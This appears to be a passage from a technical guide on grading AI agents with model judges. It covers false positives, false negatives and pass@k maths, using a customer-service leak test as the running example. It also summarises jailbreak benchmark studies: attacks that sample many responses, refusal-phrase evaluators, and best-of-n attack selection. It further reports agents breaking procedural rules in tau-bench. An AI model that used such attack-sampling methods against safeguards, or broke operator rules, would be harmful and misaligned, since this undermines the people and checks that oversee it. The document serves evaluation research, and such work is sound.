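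Showing the judge the correct plan helped some models and hurt others. With the same Llama agent and hard requests, QwQ-32B's alignment rose from 76.6% to 84.1%. But across all the tests, the correct plan lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges followed the plan's order of steps too strictly and penalised valid alternatives.

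To test this, they gave Gemini a plan from an unrelated request. On medium and hard requests, its alignment was the same as with the correct plan and about 6 points lower than with no plan. They interpret this as anchoring on the reference. But if Gemini had been comparing each answer closely with the plan, an unrelated plan should have lowered alignment far more. Having any plan, regardless of its content, may have made Gemini stricter. Evaluators who give a judge a reference answer should check that it improves the verdicts, including on runs that reached the goal by another route.

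The largest gain came from a structured rubric with a separate score for each of the four criteria. For one combination of judge and agent, it added 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt when the judge also had the correct plan. For another, it added 3.9 points on easy requests but did slightly worse than the free-form prompt on hard ones. Switching QwQ-32B's extended reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

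### Web and phone agents

A stronger judge did help in some other tests. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 expert-labelled trajectories from four web agents, the data that Li later reanalysed. None of the 12 judges tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted as successful had failed. With the same prompt and page information, GPT-4o reached 69.8% precision and the smaller GPT-4o mini 61.5%.

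Giving the judge more evidence raised its precision only slightly. GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor a text version of the final page, 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both. About 93% of its flags for harmful side effects, such as an unnecessary purchase, were wrong. The benchmarks' own programs had a higher precision for success, at 83.8%, but they marked as successful only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, so the judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with a program.

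More recent judges did better at grading phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 runs, about half of them successful. Given a simple prompt and a series of screenshots, five models achieved accuracies from 84.9% to 90.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, and its estimates ranked the agents in almost the same order as the human labels did. Pairs of annotators had agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so a judge had little room to do better.

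The quality of the evidence affected accuracy here too. At about the same cost, GPT-5 mini judged 91.2% of runs correctly with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones. Phone tasks may suit model judges because the screen often shows whether the task is done, whereas the result of a customer-service request is recorded in a database.

### Whether newer judges have the same limits

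Most of these judges are now old. Advani's date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in the tool-calling study is GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, so the AUROC limit of 0.65 and the alignment of about 80% apply to the judges tested and may not hold for newer ones.

There is some evidence that newer judges still make many mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026. For every judge, exact agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance. But those tests used English text, not agent trajectories. GPT-6 Sol also accepted many failed patches in Li's coding study, especially from stronger agents. It couldn't run the code, so missing evidence may explain some of its errors. An evaluator who uses a newer judge has to repeat the diagnostic tests on labelled runs.

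### How many human labels a judge can save

Even a fairly accurate judge may not save much human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is right no more often than the model it grades, the best correction for its errors can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many extra runs the judge grades.

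The proof begins with the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI++, described earlier, is the most precise unbiased correction for yes-or-no scores. With unlimited runs graded by the judge, it makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the notation of the earlier sections,

ρ² = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

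They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true outcomes is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's true score. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

Suppose a strong agent solves 900 of 1,000 requests and the judge is wrong on 100 runs, as many as the agent failed. Even if the judge catches all 100 failures, it also rejects 100 solved runs, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead missed some of the failures, its verdicts would be worth less.

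The limit of two also applies to safety tests, where the agent's score is the share of safe runs. The broadband company's first judge catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs. If the agent leaks in 20% of runs, the judge is wrong less often than the agent leaks, so the limit doesn't apply, but each label is still worth only about 1.75 labels without a judge. If a safer agent leaks in 5% of runs, the judge is wrong in 10.5%, and each label is worth only 1.25, so the company's 200 labels give about as much information as 250 without a judge. The judge saves less labelling as the agent gets safer, even though it is no worse at recognising leaks.

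Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The value of a label stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They used models from 2024, but the proof applies to any models as long as its assumptions hold, which an evaluator has to check.

The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, a random sample of labelled runs, and an unbiased correction that does not model how scores depend on the task. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict can reduce the number of labels needed, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for PPI++. Dividing the runs into groups and sampling each separately can also help, though in their tests it rarely did much better at the frontier.

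The limit's easiest assumption to avoid is that the judge is wrong at least as often as the agent. If the judge makes half as many errors as the agent, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can be more accurate than the agent when checking a task is easier than doing it. For example, it may be able to run a program's tests but not repair the program, or look up a refund but not negotiate one. Tools can also help, and Shi and colleagues found that judges made fewer errors when they could inspect the final state of an agent's environment. Giving the judge information that the agent doesn't have, such as a list of planted private data, can also reduce errors. Dorner and colleagues add that a specialised grader may escape the limit if there is plenty of data to train it.

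Giving the broadband company's judge better evidence could help far more than replacing it with a larger model that sees the same record. Suppose a complete log of outgoing messages lets the judge catch 95% of leaks and wrongly flag only 1% of clean runs. If the agent leaks in 5% of runs, each label would then be as useful as about 4.6 labels without a judge, so the company's 200 labels would be equivalent to roughly 900. This gain is approximate because 200 random runs would contain only about ten leaks.

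## How grading error changes when an agent gets several attempts

With a full log of outgoing messages, the broadband company's judge wrongly flags only 1% of clean runs. But if a fraudster calls 50 times and the agent never leaks anything, the judge has a 39.5% chance of reporting at least one leak, assuming false alarms are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to illustrate how repeated attempts can amplify a judge's errors.

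The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on a task every time, extra attempts don't add any false alarms.

### When one success is enough

On a single attempt, as shown earlier, the judge reports the event at the rate

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true rate. If attempts are independent, the chance that the judge marks none of *k* attempts is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so

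reported pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The real pass@k has the same form, with *p* in place of *q*. For an agent that never succeeds, *p* is zero and *q* equals *f*, so the reported figure has a floor of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

For example, a judge with an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 5% might grade two agents, one that never leaks and one that leaks in 2% of calls.

| Calls (*k*) | Never leaks: real | Never leaks: reported | Leaks in 2%: real | Leaks in 2%: reported |
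|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 2% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 23% | 10% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 0% | 99.4% | 87% | 99.9% |

At ten calls, the judge reports a leak for 40% of callers to an agent that never leaks. The gap between the two agents' reported rates grows from under 2 points at one call to about 10 points at ten calls. With many more calls it shrinks, because both rates approach 100%. At 100 calls the gap is half a point, although the agents' true rates differ by 87 points.

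Leaks the judge misses matter much less here. With no false positives and the same *s* of 90%, the second agent's reported pass@10 would be 17%, close to the real 18%.

When *f* is small, the floor is roughly *k* × *f*. To keep it below 1% over ten calls, the company needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's rate is that low takes about 3,000 labelled clean runs with no false positives, and the company's first sample had 160 clean runs.

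### When every attempt has to succeed

False negatives cause most of the error when an agent has to succeed every time. If *p* is now the probability that the agent handles a request correctly, and *q* the probability that the judge marks it correct, the real pass^k is *p*^*k* and the reported one is *q*^*k*. An agent that handles 90% of requests correctly has a real pass^8 of 43%. The same judge passes 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones, so *q* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 81.5%, and the reported pass^8 is 19%.

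Even a perfect agent can't score above *s*^*k*. With this judge, a perfect agent's reported pass^8 would be 43%, so a customer could not distinguish it from an accurately graded agent that fails a tenth of its attempts. Improving the judge's *s* from 90% to 99% would raise the first agent's reported score from 19% to 42%, close to its true score. Removing all the judge's false positives instead would lower the reported score slightly, to just under 19%.

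### Which errors matter for which claim

Safety evaluators usually use pass@k, with harm as the event, to test whether an agent can ever do something harmful, and pass^k, with good behaviour as the event, to test whether it always behaves well. When every run is either harmful or well behaved, the two rates add up to 100%, and a false positive in one count is a false negative in the other. For example, if 40% of callers appear to get at least one leak, the other 60% appear to get none.

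It is therefore safer to ask which grading mistake would make the claim wrong. A claim that an agent leaks to persistent callers can be wrong because of false alarms, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every call. A claim that the agent doesn't leak depends on the judge catching leaks. If the agent leaks in 2% of calls and the judge misses half the leaks but raises no false alarms, the reported pass@10 is just under 10% instead of 18%. Extra calls help somewhat, because each real leak gives the judge another chance to catch one, but they don't help with a kind of leak that the judge always misses.

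No single judge is best for both pass@k and pass^k. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the graders used to train models, reports errors for two graders of mathematics answers. One had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, had only 2.0% false positives but rejected 39.2% of correct answers. If their errors were independent across attempts, the results would be as follows.

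| Grader | pass@10 reported for an agent that never succeeds | pass^8 reported for a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lenient grader | 98% | 24% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 18% | 2% |

AceMath-7B-RM is far better than the other grader for finding out whether an agent can solve a problem at all, but far worse for showing that the agent solves it reliably. The two graders were tested on different sets, and the wrong answers given to AceMath-7B-RM were artificially corrupted ones, so the figures don't show which grader is better on the same answers.

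### When the errors belong to particular tasks

Suppose that in one of the company's test tasks, the caller and her former husband have the same initials and surname. The judge mistakes her account record for his and reports a leak every time. It doesn't make this mistake on the other tasks. If 5% of tasks cause this kind of error, *f* is still 5% on a single attempt, but the floor stays at 5% however many times the agent tries.

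The formula for independent attempts still applies within each task. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives each task its own true and false positive rates and has the judge read every answer in a fresh context, so that one verdict can't influence the next. Because the rates can still differ between tasks, the floor for a whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − *f*ᵢ)^*k* over the tasks, where *f*ᵢ is the false positive rate on task *i*. All four patterns below have an average *f* of 5%.

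| How the false positives are spread | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on a twentieth of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average, the floor is highest when every task has the same rate. The usual formula assumes equal rates, so its result is close to a worst case. An evaluator who knows only the average *f* can't tell whether the floor over 100 attempts is 5% or 99%.

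False negatives can also be concentrated in particular tasks. If the judge always rejects correct work on a tenth of the tasks and grades the rest correctly, a perfect agent's reported pass^k is 90% for every *k*, rather than falling to the 43% calculated above for *k* = 8. But an agent will never get credit for solving one of those tasks, however many attempts it makes.

Real errors seem to be partly of this kind. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked code with a benchmark's ordinary unit tests and then with a much larger set. Most of the wrong solutions that the ordinary tests accepted came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in model judges, whose accuracy varied widely from one harmful request to another and who tended to fail on the same responses.

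Reference labels can also have task-specific errors. Stroebl and his co-authors found 28 tasks on which every solution that passed the ordinary tests failed the larger set, regardless of which model wrote it. They traced this mainly to a fault in the larger set's comparison code and excluded the tasks. An evaluator who trusted the reference labels would have blamed the grader for errors it had not made.

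### Telling the patterns apart

The company can begin by having the judge grade the same trajectories again. Suppose the specialists find ten clean runs that the judge marked as leaks. If the judge flags clean runs at random 5% of the time, a second grading would probably flag none or one of the ten. If it flags all ten again, something in the runs or the tasks causes the error. The company should use the judge's normal settings and keep the first verdict out of the judge's context. A judge set to always choose its most likely words may repeat even an arbitrary verdict.

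Regrading a run can't show whether a stable error comes from the task or only from that run. To find out, the company has to compare different runs of the same task. The agent may, for example, have used an ambiguous phrase in one call and not in the others. Such errors still accumulate over repeated calls, because each call gives the agent another chance to use the phrase.

Suppose it has 40 tasks with five clean runs of each, and the judge wrongly flags ten of the 200 runs. If the errors are unrelated to the task, they should fall on about nine different tasks. If they belong entirely to the task, they will fill all five runs of two tasks. Counting pairs makes the comparison more exact. There are 400 pairs of runs from the same task, and the judge should be wrong about both runs in roughly one pair under the first explanation and in 20 pairs under the second. The correlation between errors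 on the same task is

(share of pairs with two errors − *f*²) / [*f* × (1 − *f*)]

It is 0 when errors don't depend on the task, and 1 when the task fully determines them. With only ten errors, the estimate will be rough. The most efficient way to improve it is to label more runs of the tasks where the judge has already made a mistake, but the estimate of *f* must exclude these extra runs.

Grading a run several times reduces error only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had a model check each piece of reasoning three times. If the checks are independent, requiring all *n* to pass reduces the false positive rate from *f* to *f*^*n*. Accepting a run that passes any check reduces the false negative rate from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the chance that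 a successful run passes one check. Requiring three passes would cut a 5% false positive rate to about 0.01%, but the share of successful runs that pass would fall from 90% to 73%.

Using several different judges does not guarantee independent checks either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

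### Estimating pass@k from extra attempts

Evaluators often run more attempts than the *k* they want to report, which gives a steadier estimate. The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and a set of 164 programming problems. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

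pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* contain no success. Evaluators calculate this for each task, then average over the tasks. The Codex study used 200 attempts per problem and values of *k* up to 100.

Suppose one of 20 attempts succeeds and *k* is 10. Half of all possible selections of ten attempts include the success, so the estimated pass@10 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 5% into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives 40%. This shortcut is too low on average because the formula is curved, so chance variation in the observed rate lowers the result. For pass^k, Yao and colleagues use C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and the corresponding shortcut, *p*^*k*, is too high on average. If 16 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimated pass^8 is 10%, while the shortcut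 gives 17%.

Neither estimator can correct the judge's errors. In the Codex study, *c* was the number of programs that passed the unit tests, and in a model-graded test it is the number of attempts that the judge approves. If the one approved attempt in 20 was a false positive, the estimate for that task is still 50% when it should be zero. The estimates average to the 40% floor over many tasks that the agent can never do, if *f* is 5% on each. The estimator is unbiased for how often the judge will approve at least one of ten attempts, but the evaluator wants to know how often the agent will succeed in at least one.

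### Correcting each task before combining attempts

Rogan and Gladen's formula, given earlier, turns *q* into *p* for a single attempt. Substituting it into the formula for repeated attempts gives, for one task,

real pass@k = 1 − [(*s* − *q*) / (*s* − *f*)]^*k*

Evaluators have to apply this to each task and then average the results. Suppose the company has 100 tasks. The agent leaks half the time on ten of them and never on the other 90, and the judge has an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 5% on every task. Over ten calls the agent will almost certainly leak on the ten bad tasks, so its real pass@10 is 10%.

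| Method | Resulting pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Correct each task, then combine the attempts | 10% |
| Average all the tasks, correct the average, then combine the attempts | 40% |
| Combine the attempts, then apply the single-attempt correction | 48% |

Averaging the tasks first gives a correct single-attempt leak rate of 5%, but then treats the leaks as if they could happen on any task. Applying the single-attempt correction last fails because *s* and *f* describe one verdict, and the error rates differ after ten verdicts.

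Success rates can vary enormously between tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On each one, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over tasks usually fell far more slowly, because a small share of tasks had very low success rates. A judge's false positives also do the most harm on those tasks. If an agent succeeds in one attempt in 1,000 and *f* is 5%, about 98% of the successes that the judge reports are false.

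Correcting each task separately takes a lot of data. Suppose the company makes ten calls per task to an agent that never leaks, and knows *s* and *f* exactly. If no calls are flagged, the corrected leak rate is −6%, which the company would presumably set to zero. If one call is flagged, the corrected rate is +6%, which implies a pass@10 of 45%. Over many such tasks, the estimated pass@10 averages about 22%, though the true value is zero. Keeping the negative values is no better, because the average becomes −24%. Even with 100 calls per task, setting negative values to zero gives an average of about 9%.

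The company also has to know *s* and *f* for each task. Using the average *f* fails when the judge's errors depend on the task. If the judge flags every call on one task, correcting with the average *f* gives a leak rate above 100%, so the task still counts as a certain leak.

An evaluator can instead estimate how success rates are distributed across all the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues do this because *n* attempts cannot measure a success rate below 1 in *n* on any single task. In their tests on artificial data, this method predicted the effect of further attempts with much less sampling than fitting a curve to the averages. They treat every recorded success as real, so an evaluator would have to add the judge's errors to the model and assume how *f* varies between tasks. The result could depend heavily on that assumption, which would be hard to test with only a few attempts per task.

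### Fixed attempts, early stopping and picking the best run

Evaluators can run all *k* attempts whatever the judge decides, stop at the first attempt the judge approves, or run all *k* and have the judge pick the best one. They may report any of these as "success with *k* attempts". For an agent with a true success rate of 2% and the judge used above, ten attempts at a task would give these results.

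| Procedure | Average attempts run | Judge reports a success | At least one run succeeded | Chosen run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed attempts | 10 | 50% | 18% | no run chosen |
| Stop at the first approved run | 7.5 | 50% | 15% | 13% |
| Judge picks one of the runs it approves | 10 | 50% | 18% | 13% |

With early stopping, the judge reports a success just as often as with fixed attempts, and the evaluation needs a quarter fewer runs. But the skipped runs may have contained real successes, which regrading can't recover. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that when one grader decides when to stop and another grades the saved responses, the second can grade only what the agent produced before the stop. The Chen estimator doesn't work on early-stopped data because it assumes that the number of attempts was fixed in advance.

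Allowing more retries doesn't make the approved run any more likely to be right. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the error rate for an agent that retries until a checker approves. In the notation used here, the approved run is wrong with probability

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*s* × *p* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

and the average number of attempts is 1/*q*. For the agent with a 2% success rate, 73% of approved runs are wrong and approval takes about 15 attempts. If the agent succeeded half the time, only about 5% would be wrong with the same judge. Stroebl and his co-authors draw the consequence for comparisons between models. If a weak model's approved answers are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up.

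Requiring two approvals of each run would reduce the share of approved runs that are wrong from 73% to 13% and raise the average number of attempts to about 54. Zhao and colleagues assume here that the two checks err independently, both among right runs and among wrong runs. If both checks made the same mistakes on the same runs, 73% of approved runs would still be wrong.

When tasks differ in difficulty, later approvals are less trustworthy than earlier ones. The agent solves most of the easy tasks on its first attempt, so later attempts are mainly at hard tasks, where it is usually wrong. Stroebl and his co-authors illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's coding results. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the agent solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. On every attempt, the tests accept all correct solutions and a quarter of wrong ones.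 With these values, about 16% of the solutions approved on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

When a judge picks the best of several runs, the result depends on how the chosen run is scored. If the same judge also decides whether that run succeeded, the result is ordinary pass@k, including its false positives, because the highest score passes the threshold whenever any score does. If a reliable check scores the chosen run, the result measures the combined performance of the agent and the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of *k* programs. With 100 programs per problem, one version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when such an oracle picked the program. It solved 44.5% when the pick was the program to which the model gave the highest average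 probability, and 37.7% with a single attempt. The 33-point gap between the two selection methods consists of problems for which the model wrote a correct program but the probability-based method picked an incorrect one.

A judge with a graded scale can do better than the 13% in the table if it gives real successes higher scores than its false positives. It can also do worse, because the highest of many scores may belong to the most convincing failure. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge on the runs it selects as well as on ordinary single runs. The risk is greater when an attacker uses the judge's scores to improve its next attempt. The attempts are then no longer independent, and *f* may rise as the attacker learns what the judge accepts.

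For its leak test, the company should make a fixed number of calls for each task, keep going after the first reported leak, and save every trajectory. The specialists can then find out how many callers really received private data and whether the judge's false alarms came from many tasks or a few.

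## Scoring rules for repeated attempts and what studies have found

The broadband company has ten calls for each of 100 test tasks, with a verdict from the judge on every call. It has to combine each set of ten verdicts into one result. The usual rule counts a task as a leak if the judge flags any of its ten calls, so false positives build up over repeated attempts. Studies of chatbots, coding models and customer-service agents show how much the scoring rule and the grader can change a result. Several methods reduce false positives, but most also miss more real leaks or change what the test measures.

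### When the most persistent method looks best

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Some methods sampled few responses per request, while one sampled up to 10,000. The StrongREJECT judge model scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had marked harmful. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

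People rated 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of StrongREJECT's positives in the sample were correct. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher level of the harm scale, which is consistent with the counts.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response, the problem discussed earlier for agents. With unaltered requests, one judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

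People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals. A judge could grade those refusals correctly and still do no better than chance on the few responses that decide whether an attack counts as a success, so these results don't mean that the judges would perform at chance on all responses. Because people didn't label the unflagged responses, the study also can't show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

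The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. On one model, the method that sampled most had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate. In a hypothetical case, a method that samples many times, with a reported rate of 90% and a judge precision of 20%, has a corrected rate of 18%. A method that samples few times, with a reported rate of 50% and a judge precision of 60%, has a corrected rate of 30%.

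This correction is reasonable if the evaluator stops at the first positive for each request. It can be too harsh if a request has several positives, because only one has to be real. With a precision of 22%, five independent positives would include at least one real success 71% of the time. But if all five come from the same misunderstanding, the chance is still 22%. The study recommends collecting several positives for each request. It found that the method that sampled most needed considerably more positives before a real success became likely.

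Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that drawing more responses raised the measured success of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points. False positives affect such a result less when most successful runs contain several harmful responses.

### Asking the same question 100 times

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of evaluator matters when a model gets many attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one response per request, all three evaluators reported a 0% success rate. With 100 responses per request, the rates were very different.

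| Evaluator | Requests with a reported success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with a written rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The phrase search counted a success if any of the 100 responses lacked a listed refusal phrase, even if that response was incoherent. The evaluators also combined the responses differently. The classifier, for instance, graded only one, which a separate model chose.

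If the manual estimate is right, the phrase search wrongly reported success on 29 requests. But that estimate relied on one author's subjective judgement, and the researchers had no reference labels for individual responses, so they can't say which evaluator was wrong or how often. The 39.5% figure quoted earlier came from an assumed error rate, not from a measurement of these evaluators.

The same study compared eight attack methods. One that used the best of four responses ranked first when the phrase search scored the responses (96.0%) and last when the Qwen3 evaluator did (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 responses this method had selected from one model and found that 31 only restated the request.

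The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. With the Qwen3 evaluator, a method allowed up to 25 responses scored 64%, against 32% for a method allowed one. When both could use up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The new limit also cut the first method's search from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting results for several numbers of attempts. They also suggest sending the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed, to separate the effect of the attack from that of asking again.

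### How many attempts are worth making

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues also used the coding data described earlier to work out when a model should stop retrying. They gave each correct program a reward of 1 and penalized each wrong program that passed the ordinary tests, then calculated the average reward for different limits on the number of attempts. If no program passed, the reward was zero.

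When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the calculation did not penalize computing time. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. With lower penalties, the best limit varied, and for some models it was much higher.

A simple rule explains the result. If a wrong program costs *c* times what a correct one is worth, accepting a program pays off on average only if the chance that it is wrong is below

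1 / (1 + *c*)

In the two-group model described earlier, 16% of programs approved on the first attempt were wrong, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. An attempt is worthwhile only if this share is below a limit, which depends on how the harm from a wrong program compares with the benefit of a correct one. If the two are equal, the limit is 50%, so two attempts are worthwhile. If the harm is four times the benefit, the limit is 20% and only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it is eight times the benefit, the limit is 11% and even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

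This calculation covers when to use a program, not how many calls the broadband company should make. The company can make as many calls as it likes if it checks the results afterwards, but it can use the same reasoning to decide when to act on an unchecked verdict. If withdrawing a safe agent by mistake does four times as much harm as catching a leak does good, the judge's positive verdicts need a precision of at least 80%.

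Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how model-written tests would change their findings. The two studies of harmful requests described above have since raised the same concern about model judges. It has also come up in image generation, where *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five slow image generators with faster versions on four benchmarks. The faster version was ahead in all 20 comparisons when each made a single image, but the slower one caught up or overtook it in 16 of them when each could make up to 256.

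A reversal like this could come from false positives, since the automatic evaluators had 256 chances to make one. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on reversals at moderate numbers of images. They also measured the evaluators' false positive rates and recalculated the results with a version of pass@k that false positives can't affect. They report that all their comparisons held up. Researchers who test agents could run similar checks before claiming that one agent overtakes another after many attempts.

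### What a stricter grader does to pass@k and pass^k

Adding requirements to a grader can greatly reduce pass^k but have little effect on pass@k. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three agents four times on each *τ-bench* task. It scored the runs first by the benchmark's own success measure, then by that measure plus a requirement that GPT-5, acting as judge, find no violation of six procedural rules, such as following company policy, reporting data accurately and doing what the agent had promised. The retail results were as follows.

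| Agent | pass@4, benchmark only | pass@4, with procedure | pass^4, benchmark only | pass^4, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 87% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 83% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 84% | 36% | 46% | 3% |

The stricter grader rejected about 27% of GPT-5's successful retail runs. This hardly changed pass@4, because most tasks still had at least one acceptable run, but a single rejection kept a task from counting towards pass^4. If the rejections had fallen at random on successful runs, pass^4 would have dropped to about 17%. The actual figure was 24%, which suggests the violations were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

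Pass@k is not always so stable. Mistral's pass@4 fell by 48 points because the model broke the rules so often that many tasks had no acceptable run left. Its pass^4 fell less, by 43 points, partly because it started at only 46%. In relative terms, pass^4 fell more, by 93% compared with 57% for pass@4.

The second set of scores also defines success differently, so the gap between the two sets doesn't measure grading error. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs in which the judge had found a violation, and confirmed its finding in 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. This check can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which may have raised its score.

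### Comparing ways to limit false alarms

The broadband company can apply different rules to the same ten calls. The next table assumes a judge with an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 5%, and independent errors and attempts. The review row also assumes that the specialists make no mistakes. The stricter threshold uses invented rates of 70% for *s* and 1% for *f*. The last column gives the chance that a task counts as a leak if exactly one of its ten calls contains a leak.

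| Rule for ten calls | Reported for an agent that never leaks | Reported for an agent that leaks in 2% of calls | Task with one real leak counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive | 40% | 50% | 94% |
| Any positive that specialists confirm | 0% | 17% | 90% |
| At least two positives | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Any call flagged by two independent judges | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Any positive above a stricter threshold | 10% | 21% | 73% |
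| **Perfect judge, any positive** | **0%** | **18%** | **100%** |

### Reviewing every positive

If the agent never leaks, the judge will flag about 50 of the 1,000 calls, and the specialists can read them all. If it leaks in 2% of calls, the judge will flag about 67, of which 18 are real leaks. The review removes the false alarms, but about two leaks will remain among the 933 unflagged calls, which nobody reads.

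Reviewing only flagged calls won't catch leaks that the judge misses, so the company should mix in a random sample of unflagged calls. This also hides the judge's verdicts from the specialists. If the specialists wrongly confirm one false alarm in 20, an agent that never leaks will still have a reported leak rate of about 2.5% over ten calls.

The reviewing work grows with the number of attempts. At 10,000 attempts per task, an *f* of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms per task. If the company only needs to know whether any call leaked, the specialists can stop reading a task's flagged calls after they confirm one leak. But if all of a task's flagged calls are false alarms, they have to read every one. They could read a random sample instead, but they might miss a task's only real leak.

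### Requiring two positives

Requiring two positives takes no extra work and lowers the false floor over ten calls from 40% to 9%. However, the score then measures whether the agent leaks at least twice, rather than whether it ever leaks. With a perfect judge, an agent that leaks in 2% of calls would score 18% under the usual rule but only 1.6% under the two-positive rule. The 14% in the table is close to 18% only because false alarms make up for most of the real leaks that the two-positive rule excludes.

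If a task has only one real leak, it counts just 34% of the time, and only when the judge also makes at least one false alarm. The rule is therefore a poor choice for the company, since one call is enough to expose a customer's phone number. It makes more sense for testing whether someone can repeat an attack.

Two positives are also too few when there are many attempts, because the false floor over 100 calls is still 96%. Requiring ten positives would lower it to about 3%, but an agent that leaked in two of the 100 calls would usually pass. If the judge makes the same mistake every time on 5% of tasks, the floor stays at 5% even if the company makes ten calls and requires all ten to be positive.

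### Adding a second judge or raising the threshold

The company could use two judges and count a call only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, this lowers *f* from 5% to 0.25% but raises the share of leaks missed from 10% to 19%. Counting a call that either judge flags lowers the share missed to 1% but raises the false floor over ten calls to 64%.

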